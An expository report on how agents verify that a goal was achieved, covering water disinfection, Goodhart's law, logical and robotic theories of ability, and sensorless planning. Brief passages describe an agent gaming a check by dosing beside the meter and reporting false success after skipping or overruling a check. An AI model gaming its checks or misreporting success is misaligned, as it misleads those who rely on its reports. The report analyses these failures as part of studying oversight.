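# Checking whether a goal was achieved: proxy failure and the limits of unverifiable instructions

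## Outcomes, signals and beliefs about success

Anyone who acts on an instruction has to decide when the job is done. A plumber closes the valve and looks for drips, a central bank reads the inflation figures, and an AI agent (a program that takes actions such as editing files or running equipment) reads what its tools return. Each forms a belief about the result from this evidence, and based on that belief stops, tries again or reports to whoever gave the instruction. The belief can be wrong, and the evidence can be late or missing. Much of the trouble comes from proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for a result that is hard to observe. A proxy fails when it diverges from the result. Economists, engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have all worked on parts of this problem, using their own terms.

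### A tank of water

At nine in the morning, an instructor tells an agent to make the water in a 10,000-litre tank safe to drink by noon. The agent has a supply of chlorine, a meter that shows the chlorine concentration immediately, and access to a nearby laboratory that can grow bacteria from a sample. For now, it doesn't matter whether the agent is a person, a robot or a program.

The outcome is the state of the world that the instruction asks for. In this example, it is a tank with no harmful bacteria in it at noon. This is narrower than "safe to drink", which would also cover viruses, parasites and poisons. Whether the outcome holds does not depend on what anyone believes, and nobody in the example observes it directly. *Microbial aspects*, the chapter on microbes in the World Health Organization's drinking-water guidelines, explains why: the concentrations of germs that correspond to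 a tolerable risk are typically below one organism in 10,000 to 100,000 litres. To look for the germs themselves, a laboratory would have to test the whole tank, and perhaps ten tanks of the same size.

The agent and the instructor observe signals, which depend on the outcome and on other things too. The chlorine reading is evidence about a cause of the outcome, since chlorine kills bacteria. According to WHO, the chlorine concentration multiplied by the contact time predicts how well it does so. For Salmonella and several other gut bacteria, a product below 1 (milligrams per litre times minutes) is enough to kill 99 per cent. Half a milligram per litre for thirty minutes gives 15, which leaves a wide margin. But these figures assume that the microbes float freely in water of roughly neutral pH. Cloudy water weakens the chlorine, and slime on wet surfaces shelters bacteria such as Legionella.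 The parasite Cryptosporidium needs a product above 30, so a reading can indicate that the chlorine killed Salmonella without indicating whether it killed Cryptosporidium.

The laboratory culture is a different kind of evidence because it detects a trace that contamination leaves behind. A technician adds nutrients to 100 millilitres of the water, or to a filter it has passed through, keeps it warm and looks for growth of E. coli, a mostly harmless gut bacterium whose presence indicates faeces. Health Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* (2020) lists methods that take 16 to 48 hours, most of them about 24. If the agent draws its sample at ten, after the chlorine has had time to work, the result arrives at about ten the next morning, roughly 22 hours after the deadline.

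A check is a procedure that turns signals into a verdict, achieved or not achieved. "Achieved if the meter shows at least half a milligram per litre after thirty minutes" is a check. So is the Canadian limit of no detectable E. coli in 100 millilitres. The same kind of signal can be used in a lenient check or a strict one. For example, Health Canada asks for clean results from at least two consecutive sets of samples, 24 hours apart, before an operator lifts a boil-water order issued after an E. coli finding.

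The agent's belief about whether it has succeeded is distinct from both the outcome and the signal. An agent may doubt a good reading because it knows the meter is old, or be confident without checking because it remembers pouring in the chlorine. What it does next depends on this belief. The distinction is easy to overlook in a simple machine, whose designer has wired the result of the check directly to the next action.

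### Four combinations of verdict and fact

Suppose that the agent believes its check. The verdict can then agree or disagree with the fact in four ways.

| | No harmful bacteria in the tank | Harmful bacteria in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: achieved** | Correct pass. The agent stops and truthfully reports success. | False pass. The agent stops and reports success, and people drink the water. |
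| **Verdict: not achieved** | False fail. The agent doses the tank again, or at noon reports a failure that did not happen. | Correct fail. The agent doses the tank again, or at noon truthfully reports failure. |

The agent knows which row it is in but not which column, so it acts the same way and writes the same report after a false pass as after a correct one. A false success is a report that a task is done when it is not. An agent can report a false success in good faith after a false pass, but it can also do so after skipping the check or overruling an unfavorable verdict.

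A false fail wastes time and chlorine, but the agent takes a new reading when it retries and may notice the mistake. It has no such chance after a false pass, because it stops looking. Routine testing in waterworks also follows up faster on a fail than on a pass. Health Canada tells an operator who finds E. coli to sample again immediately, whereas after a clean result from water leaving a treatment plant, the next culture may be a week away.

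Both errors have ordinary causes. Contamination often comes and goes, so a single sample can miss it. Bacteria under stress can enter a state in which they are alive but will not grow on laboratory media. Health Canada lists disinfectants among the stresses that cause this, so the agent's own treatment can make the test miss live bacteria. The standard cultures also rely on an enzyme that most samples of E. coli O157:H7, one of the dangerous strains, do not produce in active form. All of these lead to false passes, and some towns have had outbreaks of disease when their water was within the limits of the time. False fails occur because the great majority of E. coli are harmless, and some strains live in soil and sand independently of any faeces. Health Canada still treats every detection in drinking water as unacceptable, because contamination that carries harmless strains may also carry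 dangerous microbes.

### Goodhart's law and the check as a proxy

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by targeting the quantity of money. That quantity can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated this as a law: a statistical pattern that people have observed tends to break down once someone tries to use it as a means of control. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, not on theory.

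The most quoted version of Goodhart's law is a 1997 rewording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, according to which a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into a target. Goodhart's own wording is more exact about what breaks down, which is a relationship between two quantities observed before anyone tried to exploit it. A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University gives an everyday example. Sales of wedding rings correlate with marriages, and marriages correlate with births, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings.

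A check is a proxy because its result describes the signals, and the instruction was about something else. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalizes this. Let G(s) be how well a state of the world s serves the real goal, and M(s) the value of some measure in that state. A regulator who knows too little to act on G acts on M instead, and accepts any state in which M(s) is at least some threshold c. In the tank, M is the chlorine reading after thirty minutes and c is half a milligram per litre. A pass establishes that M is at least c, but it supports a conclusion about G only to the extent that M and G are correlated. Whoever chose c learned how they are correlated from earlier tanks, where people were trying to clean the water and the reading was a result of that effort. An agent that pours its chlorine beside the probe meets the threshold and leaves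 most of the tank untreated. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the relationship between measure and goal can fail, and deliberate gaming is only one of them. The check remains a proxy even without gaming, and the false passes in the laboratory happen without anyone trying to produce them.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When people ask whether a goal "can be checked", they may have any of three different things in mind.

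Planners call a goal reachable if the agent's actions are sure to produce it. Whether the agent can make the water in the tank safe depends on chlorine, mixing and time. Testing does not contribute directly, because it kills no bacteria, and a tank that nobody tests may be perfectly safe. KWR's *Microbiological risk assessment* (2016), from a Dutch water research institute, states that tests on a waterworks' finished water do not in themselves provide safety but verify that the protective measures upstream are working.

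A goal has recognizability if the agent can tell from its signals that it has reached the goal. An agent with a flawless instant detector for bacteria but no chlorine would have a recognizable goal that it could not reach. The agent in the example may be able to reach its goal without being able to tell that it has. Its dose may well be enough, but the culture will not be ready by noon, and how much it can conclude from the meter depends on how much it knows about whether the water is clear, whether the tank walls are clean and how thoroughly the chlorine has mixed.

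The instructor usually has different signals from the agent, and often fewer. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an explanatory page on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), illustrates this gap with a Sudoku. An agent solves the entire puzzle but hands over only part of the grid. The agent knows that this part belongs to a full solution, but the overseer cannot tell, even if the overseer is more intelligent. Someone who receives the message "the water is safe" without having seen the dose or the meter is in much the same position. The instructor can also have information that the agent lacks, for example if the laboratory sends its result to the instructor the next day, after the agent has finished.

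The distinction matters in practice for AI agents. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the user or institution that delegates a task from the model, the software around it and the environment in which it acts. They call success verifiable when evidence outside the model's narrative can confirm it, so asking the same model whether it believes it succeeded does not count. An agent's report is therefore one more signal, and a weak one if no independent evidence supports it. An instructor who lacks such evidence may specify a process, such as a dose and a waiting time, instead of a result.

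### The claim and its readings

This report examines the claim that an instruction cannot be reliably carried out if its fulfilment cannot be verified.

Some AI researchers make a similar argument about training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Andrej Karpathy, in a passage posted on Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2025)), treats verifiability as the best predictor of what neural networks will learn to do, because a system can practise a task if its results can be scored. Both explain how a system acquires a skill, whereas the claim concerns whether an agent that already has the skill can use it when nobody scores the result.

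The claim depends mainly on two expressions, each with more than one meaning. "Reliably" may mean that the agent will probably succeed this time. It may also mean that the agent succeeds time after time, which is much harder. An agent with a 90 per cent chance on each tank has about a 35 per cent chance of getting ten independent tanks right in a row. Zhu and Cai warn against inferring the second from the first, since a single completed run shows that a task is feasible but gives little evidence of how often it will fail. A planner may want a guarantee that the method works in every tank of a stated kind, which is stronger still. An instructor may mean that there are good enough grounds to trust the agent and let people drink.

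"Cannot be verified" is even looser. It doesn't specify when the verifying would happen or who would do it, which could be the agent, the instructor or anyone else. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which someone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. The culture poses the same problem on a smaller scale, since checking is impossible at noon but routine by the next day. Two of the properties that Wei thinks make a task verifiable point to further gaps. One is that people agree on what a good result is, and "safe to drink" is vaguer in this respect than "no harmful bacteria". The other is low noise, meaning that the test closely tracks the quality of the result, but the phrase doesn't specify how closely it must do so.

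Hardly any tank could be verified as safe if verification required certainty, because Health Canada states that an E. coli test alone cannot confirm that dangerous microbes are absent. If a well-founded probability is enough, then a meter reading, a clear tank and a long enough wait may count as verification before noon, while the culture is still in the incubator.

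## Achieving a goal and knowing that it is achieved

Reaching a goal is different from recognizing that it has been reached, but some theories of what an agent can do require both. In two of these theories, one from logic and one from robotics, an agent can achieve a goal only if it will also know when it has done so. If ability means this, no agent can carry out an instruction without some way of knowing that it has done so. How much this supports the claim depends on why the theories include this requirement and on what an agent that doesn't meet it could still do.

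### Ability in the situation calculus

Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000), in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, describe an agent in front of two doors. One leads to a treasure and the other to a monster, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1, otherwise go through door 2" always leads to the treasure, but the agent can't follow it because it can't tell whether the condition is true. If one door has a window, the agent can look first and then follow the plan. So a plan has to lead to the goal and also give the agent enough information at each step to choose the next action.

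The situation calculus is a logical language for describing a world that changes only when an agent acts. A situation is a state the world can be in. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results when the agent performs action a in situation s. The agent usually can't tell exactly which situation it is in. K(s′, s) means that in situation s the agent thinks the world could be in s′. The agent knows a statement φ if φ is true in every situation it considers possible:

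Know(φ, s) = for every s′, if K(s′, s) then φ(s′).

Most actions change the world. When the agent drops a cup, it replaces each situation it considered possible with the one that would result from dropping the cup there. A sensing action changes only what the agent knows. For example, the action senseDown checks whether a tree is down. After it, the agent discards every situation in which the tree's state differs from its actual state, so it knows whether the tree is down.

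A strategy σ assigns an action to each situation. Lespérance and colleagues first define what it is for an agent to get to a goal by following a given strategy. CanGet(φ, σ, s) is true if there is a situation s′ that meets three conditions:

- OnPath(σ, s, s′): following σ from s leads to s′.
- Know(φ, s′): in s′ the agent knows that the goal φ holds.
- In every situation from s up to but not including s′, the agent knows which action σ prescribes.

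Ability is then

Can(φ, s) = there is a σ such that Know(CanGet(φ, σ, now), s),

where "now" stands for whichever situation the agent is considering. In words, the agent can achieve φ if there is a single strategy that it knows will take it to a situation where it knows that φ holds, and if it will know what to do at each step. The strategy "go through the door that leads to the treasure" fails this test. It would work wherever the treasure is, but it prescribes door 1 in some of the situations the agent considers possible and door 2 in others, so the agent doesn't know which action comes next.

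### Felling a tree with and without a sensor

The paper's main example is an agent that wants to cut down a tree. The tree falls after some finite number of chops, but the agent doesn't know how many and considers every number possible. Each chop lowers the remaining number by one, and the agent can chop only while the tree stands.

Suppose first that the agent can perform senseDown whenever it likes. It can then alternate between sensing and chopping until it senses that the tree is down. If the tree needs three chops, the agent senses before each chop and once more after the third, when it learns that the tree is down. The same strategy works for any finite number of chops, and the agent always knows which action comes next, so Can(Down, S₀) is true.

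The agent has this ability even though it knows only that some number of chops will be enough, and can't name a number that will be. Lespérance and colleagues also tried defining ability as being able to finish within k steps, for some k known in advance. This definition works for the two doors, but it implies that an agent with a perfectly good sensor is unable to fell the tree. It is reasonable for an agent with a deadline, but too strict for one that can take as long as it needs.

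Now suppose there is no senseDown action. After ten chops, the agent knows that the tree needed at least ten, since it could not have chopped a fallen tree. But for all the agent knows, the tree needed exactly ten chops and is down, or needs more and is still standing. The same is true after any number of chops, so the agent never reaches a situation in which it knows that the tree is down, and Can(Down, S₀) is false.

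The clause Know(φ, s′) produces this result. If the definition required only that φ be true in s′, the agent without a sensor would count as able to fell the tree, because the strategy "always chop" would satisfy the definition. The agent would always know its next action, and in every situation it considers possible, some finite number of chops would bring the tree down. The tree falls under either definition, but without the sensor the agent never reaches a point where it can stop knowing that it has finished.

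The result in this example follows from a decision to count knowing that the goal holds as part of ability, so it doesn't show that an agent needs a sensor to bring a tree down. One argument for this decision is that an agent that takes on a task for someone else should be able to finish it and then, as Lespérance and colleagues put it, "go on to other business". An agent that never learns that the tree is down wouldn't know when to move on. They also describe a general-purpose program for achieving a goal, in which the agent keeps choosing and performing actions as long as it doesn't know that φ holds. Without a sensor, the tree-felling agent would never leave this loop. They prove that Can(φ, s) is true exactly when an agent that looks ahead knows how to execute the program.

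How convincing this is depends on the goal. A felled tree stays down, so not knowing when to stop chopping does little harm. An agent that has to half-fill a tank but can't tell when the water reaches the middle may keep pouring past it. To finish with the tank half full, the agent needs to recognize when it has reached the goal.

The clause requires knowledge, but some plans satisfy it without any sensing. If an agent knew from the start that the tree needed exactly five chops, it could count its chops and know after the fifth that the tree was down.

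An instructor can also put the relevant knowledge into a process instruction. Lespérance and colleagues require that an agent able to execute a program know, at every point, either which action comes next or that the program has ended. They do not require it to know whether the program has achieved anything. An agent told to add a certain dose of chlorine, stir and wait thirty minutes can know that it has done all this without knowing whether any bacteria survived. It may trust that the instructor chose a program that works.

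### Effective achievability

The definition of Can allows σ to be any function from situations to actions, including one that no machine could compute. Lin and Levesque (1998), in *What robots can do*, ask the more practical question of which goals a robot can achieve, given a description of the initial state and a set of actions, some of which return a yes-or-no sensing result. Roughly, a goal is effectively achievable if a mechanical procedure can achieve it by choosing actions based on the sensing results.

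Their main result is that a simple robot programming language is universal, which means that every effectively achievable goal has a program in the language that achieves it. They compare this to the theorem that Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can compute all the recursive functions. According to Lespérance and colleagues, a robot running one of these programs does not reason about the world or store sensor readings, and it can branch only on the result of the sensing action it has just performed. The tree-felling loop fits within these limits because the agent only has to sense whether the tree is down, stop if it is, and otherwise chop and start again.

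In this theory, a more sophisticated programming language would not let a robot achieve more goals. The robot would need a new action, a new sensor or more initial knowledge. Without senseDown, a tree-felling program has nothing to branch on, so it either chops forever or stops after the same number of chops for every tree, and no fixed number is right for all trees.

### Preimages and backprojections

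Roboticists arrived at a similar requirement while trying to automate assembly. *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots* (Lozano-Pérez, Mason and Taylor, 1984) proposed a way for a computer to plan delicate motions from the shapes of the parts and explicit estimates of sensing and control errors. The standard example is putting a peg into a hole that is only slightly wider.

*Automatic Planning of Fine Motions* (Mason, 1983) illustrates the method with a single-point robot that has to get to the bottom of a hole in a flat surface. Its direction of motion may be wrong by up to 15 degrees, and it sticks if it hits a surface within 15 degrees of head-on. It starts somewhere in a wide region above the surface, and moving straight towards the hole may fail if it starts near either end of that region. The planner works backwards from the goal. For each possible final motion, it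 computes the region from which that motion is sure to succeed. A motion slanting down to the left succeeds from a large wedge that includes the surface to the right of the hole, because a robot that lands there slides along until it drops in. The planner then looks for a motion that is sure to take the robot from its starting region into the wedge. In the finished plan, the robot deliberately hits the surface to the right of the hole, then slides left into it.

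For this plan to work, the robot has to notice that it has hit the surface. If it turns left while it is still too high, it may pass over the hole. *Preimages* (LaValle, 2020) states the general requirement that the robot recognize when each motion command has achieved its subgoal, so that it can stop and begin the next one. In a plan with several steps, the robot needs this recognition to carry out the task as well as to report on it.

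In *Robot Motion Planning with Uncertainty in Control and Sensing*, Latombe, Lazanas and Shekhar (1989) treat a motion command as a direction of motion and a termination condition, which is a test on the sensor readings that stops the robot when satisfied. A preimage of a goal for a given command is a region where any starting point guarantees that the robot will reach the goal and be in it when the termination condition stops it. For a robot that starts in a preimage, the termination condition is therefore a check that always passes eventually, and only when the robot is in the goal.

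Computing preimages is difficult because errors in both movement and sensing matter. Michael Erdmann proposed considering them one at a time. A backprojection is a region from which the motion is sure to reach the goal, whether or not the robot can tell that it has. A separate step determines whether the robot can recognize that it has reached the goal.

LaValle (2020), in *Backprojections*, draws several of these regions for a problem like the peg in the hole. The goal is the bottom edge of the hole. The command is to move straight down, but the actual direction can be anywhere within a cone around the vertical. If the robot may not touch anything except the goal, the backprojection is a triangle with the goal edge as its base. It narrows towards the top because a robot that starts higher up has more room to drift sideways. LaValle calls this triangle a strong backprojection. The weak backprojection,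 the region from which the robot might reach the goal, is far larger and has no upper limit.

The strong backprojection grows if the robot may touch the walls and there is no friction. A robot that drifts into a side wall slides down it to the goal without anyone tracking its exact position, so contact makes up for some of the robot's inaccuracy. The planner still has to leave out starting points from which the robot could get stuck, which can happen even without friction if the robot hits a horizontal edge exactly head-on.

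None of these regions depends on how good the robot's sensors are. Latombe and colleagues add the sensors with a termination condition for the same kind of task. The robot stops when its force sensor indicates contact with a horizontal surface and its position sensor reads close enough to the bottom of the hole. Both parts are necessary because there are three horizontal surfaces, the bottom and the rim on either side. If the position sensor's error is at most ρ, a peg at the bottom can give a reading up to ρ too high, and a peg on the rim can give one up to ρ too low, so the hole must be more than 2ρ deep for the readings never to overlap. With an error of up to one millimetre, the hole must be deeper than two millimetres. In a shallower hole, the same motion may still put the peg in place, but the sensor readings may not distinguish this from a peg resting on the rim.

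Erdmann (1984), in *On Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, proves that every preimage is also a backprojection. Each sensor reading, given the possible errors, is compatible with a set of positions, and the termination condition may signal success only when all of them are in the goal. The true position is always in this set, so a robot that correctly recognizes the goal must be in the goal. But a robot can also be in the goal without recognizing it, because its readings may still be compatible with positions elsewhere. Recognition is therefore the stricter requirement in this framework, and a region computed from reachability alone may be too large. Erdmann (1986), in *Using Backprojections for Fine Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, deals with this by dividing the goal into parts that the robot can recognize and then working backwards from those.

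Sometimes the way a task is set up makes it easy to recognize that the goal has been achieved. One method from Latombe and colleagues uses edges on which the robot is certain to stick. If the planner has established that the robot can't stick anywhere outside the goal, the termination condition only has to detect that the robot has stopped moving. Stopping is then a reliable proxy for being in the goal.

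### Why it helps to remember the starting point

A termination condition that uses only the current reading has to allow for every position consistent with that reading. A condition that also uses the starting region can rule out positions the robot could not have reached from there. It signals success when all the remaining positions are in the goal, so ruling out more positions lets it detect success in more cases.

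In the peg-in-hole example, suppose the hole is narrow and 1.5 millimetres deep, and the position error is again up to one millimetre. If the position reading is 0.7 millimetres above the bottom and the force reading shows contact with a horizontal surface, the peg could be at the bottom or on the rim. But if the robot started inside LaValle's triangle, the peg can't be on the rim, because no path from the triangle leads there. Any horizontal surface it touches must be the bottom, so the force reading alone is enough to confirm that the peg is there. The robot can now recognize a goal that it previously could not, with the same sensors.

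Erdmann ranks termination conditions by how much memory they use. In one example, the robot's position sensor can tell which of two points it starts from, but the two possible paths later come too close together for the sensor to distinguish them. Each path passes through its own goal region. The termination condition can recognize the goal only if it stores the first reading, which identifies the path. In another example, the starting points are too close to tell apart, but the paths separate for a while before the goal, so the condition has to store readings from the middle of the motion. Erdmann also allows some conditions to use a clock as a sensor.

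The robot's continued motion is a less obvious source of information. If the robot could have reached a position only by crossing an area where the condition would certainly have stopped it, then it can't be there. For a rectangular goal in open space, Latombe and colleagues show that using the starting region produces a larger preimage than using neither fact, and that using both produces a substantially larger one still.

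Shekhar and Latombe (1991), in *On goal recognizability in motion planning with uncertainty*, describe a subtle interaction between reachability and recognizability. The positions a robot can reach affect how it should interpret its sensor readings, and therefore what it can recognize. What it can recognize determines where it stops, and therefore which positions it can reach. The best preimage is hard to compute because it and the termination condition depend on each other. Latombe and colleagues solved particular cases but had no general algorithm. LaValle (2020) explains in *Planning with motion commands* that Erdmann had proved that no algorithm can compute preimages in every case.

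Relying on memory can also make the condition pass falsely, even when the force sensor works perfectly. If an earlier motion ended in the wrong place and the robot was never in the triangle, the peg may be resting on the rim, which produces the same force reading as resting at the bottom.

### Guarantees and correct models

The two theories use nearly the same idea of knowledge. In the situation calculus, the agent knows that the goal holds if it holds in every situation the agent considers possible. In preimage planning, the robot recognizes that it has reached the goal if every position compatible with its information is in the goal. Sensing helps in both cases by ruling out possibilities.

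Both theories also require a guarantee. If any possibility of failure remains, however improbable, the agent doesn't know it has succeeded. This is a very high standard for most ordinary goals, and neither of the tests on the water tank would meet it. So when one of these theories implies that an agent can't achieve a goal, the agent may still have an excellent chance of bringing it about, and good reason to believe that it has.

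The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. In the tree example, the agent knows exactly what chopping does, and its sensor never makes a mistake. Lespérance and colleagues require that the agent always knows whether it knows something, but they do not require the actual situation to be among those it considers possible. The agent can therefore "know" in their sense that the tree is down when it is still standing, unless we separately assume that the agent's beliefs are true.

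Latombe and colleagues allow for errors in movement and sensing, but only up to fixed limits. They also assume that only the robot moves and that the planner has a complete and accurate description of the surroundings. They defend making such assumptions explicit because people can review them to find out why a plan failed. *Rethinking synthesis of fine-motion strategies*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, questions whether planners need so much geometric detail. It cites work on insertion and grasping in which robots guided by contact forces did well with only a rough description of the shapes. This approach would make robots less dependent on an accurate model, but a robot that inserts pegs reliably may not know when it has inserted one.

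Bruce Donald dropped the requirement that a robot's plan be guaranteed to succeed, but still required the robot to recognize whether it had succeeded. As Latombe and colleagues describe them, his error detection and recovery strategies may fail, but the robot is certain to detect the failure. It can therefore report accurately whether it achieved the goal, which may be nearly as useful as guaranteed success to an instructor who can send someone else to finish the job.

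Later work replaces certainty with probability. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Pre-image backchaining in belief space for mobile manipulation*, plan for household robots whose goals are statements about their own beliefs, such as a probability above 0.95 that the cup is in the cupboard. In their test system, the robot may pick up an object only after detecting it clearly at least three times since its base last moved, because its estimates of where things are become less accurate when it moves. It repeats a step until it believes the step has worked, and replans if it no longer believes the conditions for that step hold. Such a robot can always tell whether it has achieved its goal, since it only has to check its own beliefs. But it can achieve the goal when the cup is not in the cupboard, and if its probabilities are accurate, this will happen in up to one case in twenty.

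## Whether a goal can be reliably achieved without checking

The definition of Can counts knowledge of success as part of ability, so it can't settle whether an agent that never finds out how things went will still succeed most of the time. An argument for the claim that doesn't depend on such a definition starts from the fact that things go wrong:

1. Actions sometimes fail.
2. An agent can correct a failure only if it detects the failure.
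3. An agent can detect a failure only through a signal that differs between success and failure.
4. So if an agent has no such signal, its failures stand.
5. So an agent with no such signal cannot reliably carry out its instruction.

Checking can make an agent much more likely to succeed. Suppose the agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each tank of water also has an instant, faultless test for bacteria, and treats a tank a second time if the test finds any. If the second treatment works as often as the first, the agent's chance of success on each tank rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and its chance of ten successes in a row rises from about 35 to about 90 per cent.

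The step from 4 to 5 needs the further assumption that uncorrected failures are common enough to matter. An agent whose action fails once in a million attempts can leave every failure uncorrected and still be reliable by any everyday standard. Engineers can sometimes design an action so that it hardly ever fails, even when the agent knows very little about its situation.

### Orienting parts by tilting a tray

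*An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* (Erdmann and Mason, 1988) describes a robot that turns a flat part to a known orientation without any sensors. The part drops into a tray at a random angle. When the robot tilts the tray, the part slides into a wall, along the wall or into a corner, and some tilts reduce the number of orientations it could be in. For some parts, a particular sequence of tilts leaves only one. Erdmann and Mason wrote a planner that finds such sequences using a simple model of how objects slide. *Nonprehensile Manipulation*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning (2020), mentions an early demonstration in which an L-shaped Allen wrench ended up in the same orientation however it started.

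This is surprising because one would expect a robot that moves inexactly and can't see to become less and less certain of where things are. In an example from *Basic Nondeterministic Examples*, another section of the textbook, the uncertainty does grow at first. A robot has to get from the lower right corner of a ten-by-ten grid to the upper left. A command to go left moves it one, two or three squares, and it can't tell which. After one command it could be in any of three squares, and after two commands in any of five. But the robot stops when it reaches the edge, and until then each command moves it at least one square. After nine commands to go left, all its possible positions have therefore merged into one square at the left edge, and nine commands to go up are then sure to bring it to the goal.

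Roboticists call such an arrangement a funnel. *Robustness-Aware Tool Selection and Manipulation Planning with Learned Energy-Informed Guidance* (2025) describes funnels as reducing uncertainty by acting instead of sensing, and gives the example of sliding an object along a surface to straighten it before picking it up. *Robust Peg-in-Hole Assembly under Uncertainties via Compliant and Interactive Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2025) applies the idea to inserting pegs into holes. A robot that relies on exact positioning can easily jam the peg when its errors are larger than the gap around it, whereas a funnel is meant to tolerate such errors.

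Erdmann and Mason describe the tray as replacing "environmental inquiries" with "mechanical decisions". A robot with a camera would look at the part and choose how to turn it. Tilting the tray turns a part by an amount that depends on the part's orientation, so the robot can use the same tilts every time.

The walls of the tray stop a part that has slid far enough, but they aren't a check, because a check produces a verdict and the walls don't. If a part jams halfway, the robot still performs the remaining tilts. A defender of the claim could count the walls as a check by applying the word to anything that behaves differently in different conditions, but then nearly every reliable method would contain a check and the claim would be trivial.

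### Correcting a failure without detecting it

With a funnel, there may be no errors to correct. Other methods go wrong along the way but still reach the goal, without the agent noticing any of the failures. Conformant planning, a branch of AI planning, looks for methods of both kinds. In *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti and Roveri (2011) define it as the search for a sequence of actions that is sure to achieve the goal from every possible starting state, however the actions' uncertain effects turn out. The agent gets no information while it acts. They mention that an engineer might have to control a microprocessor this way when it has just been switched on and its internal state is unknown.

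Their example is a variation on a standard puzzle. One of two packages contains an armed bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. Any dunk may clog the toilet, and the agent can't dunk anything in a clogged toilet. Flushing clears a clog. At the start, the agent doesn't know which package contains the bomb or whether the toilet is clogged. It has to end with the bomb disarmed and the toilet clear. Five actions are enough:

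| Action | What may be true afterwards | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | Bomb armed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | Bomb armed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear | 2 |
| Dunk package 1 | Bomb disarmed in package 1 or armed in package 2; toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
| Flush | Bomb disarmed in package 1 or armed in package 2; toilet clear | 2 |
| Dunk package 2 | Bomb disarmed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear or clogged | 4 |
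| Flush | Bomb disarmed, in package 1 or 2; toilet clear | 2 |

The two remaining states differ only in which package held the bomb, which doesn't affect the goal. The agent never learns which package it was, or whether either dunk clogged the toilet. If one did, the next flush cleared the clog without the agent detecting it. So an agent can sometimes correct a failure it doesn't detect.

In the sense used by Lespérance and colleagues, the agent knows at the end that it has achieved the goal, but it knows this only from its model of bombs and toilets.

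Some problems have no solution of this kind. The survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) gives the example of a security robot that must make sure a window is locked after nine in the evening. The robot knows that the window isn't open, but not whether it is locked or merely closed. Flipping the lock locks a closed window and unlocks a locked one, so the robot is just as uncertain after each flip. Pushing the window doesn't help, because that works only if it is unlocked. One look would tell the robot whether to flip the lock. If it can't look and the two states are equally likely at the start, it has a 50 per cent chance of leaving the window locked, however many times it flips the lock.

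The toilet and the window differ in what the corrective action does when nothing is wrong. Flushing a clear toilet leaves it clear, but flipping the lock on a locked window unlocks it. Treating water is more like flushing. An agent that treats every tank twice without testing can match the 99 per cent achieved by the agent with the perfect test, although nine in ten tanks didn't need the second treatment. But it can't keep adding chlorine indefinitely, and the second dose helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If the water is too cloudy for chlorine to work, an agent with a test would discover that the treatment keeps failing and could filter the water.

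In *Collision-Inclusive Manipulation Planning for Occluded Object Grasping via Compliant Robot Motions* (2024), a robot tries to grasp an object using motions that it doesn't adjust along the way, and after each attempt it tests whether its grip is stable. A failed attempt disturbs the surroundings so little that the next one still has a chance. The robot couldn't make twenty attempts without testing, because each new attempt begins by opening the gripper, which would release an object it had already grasped.

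### The coordinated attack problem

It is harder to dispute the premise that detecting a failure requires a signal that differs between success and failure. If an agent observes the same things in both cases, it has no basis for treating them differently. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) makes a similar assumption about computers that exchange messages. A computer's knowledge can depend only on the information it started with and the events it has observed since. From this assumption, the paper derives a result in which the lack of confirmation prevents success even when nothing goes wrong.

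The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy in a valley. They will win if they attack simultaneously, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who normally takes an hour but may get lost or be captured. On this particular night, he gets through every time.

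General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and General B receives it. A doesn't know that it arrived, and won't attack until he does, so B sends an acknowledgement. A receives it, but B doesn't know that, so he can't be sure that A will attack. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then he wouldn't know whether that message had arrived, and so on.

Halpern and Moses show that no finite number of messages is enough:

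1. If the messenger delivers no messages, B never hears of the plan, and there is no coordinated attack. So zero messages are not enough.
2. Suppose that k messages are not enough, for some number k, but that k + 1 are.
3. The general who sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. He would therefore attack even if the messenger had lost it.
4. The generals' plan has to guarantee that if one of them attacks, the other does too. So the general who was supposed to receive the last message must attack even if he doesn't receive it.
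5. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough. This contradicts the assumption in step 2.

If zero messages are not enough, then neither is one, then neither are two, and so on for any number of messages. Any plan that guarantees that neither general attacks alone also guarantees that neither ever attacks.

The two generals can guarantee a joint attack only if the attack is common knowledge, meaning that both know about it, both know that both know, and so on for every further level. Each message adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses prove that messages that may fail to arrive can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have existed without them.

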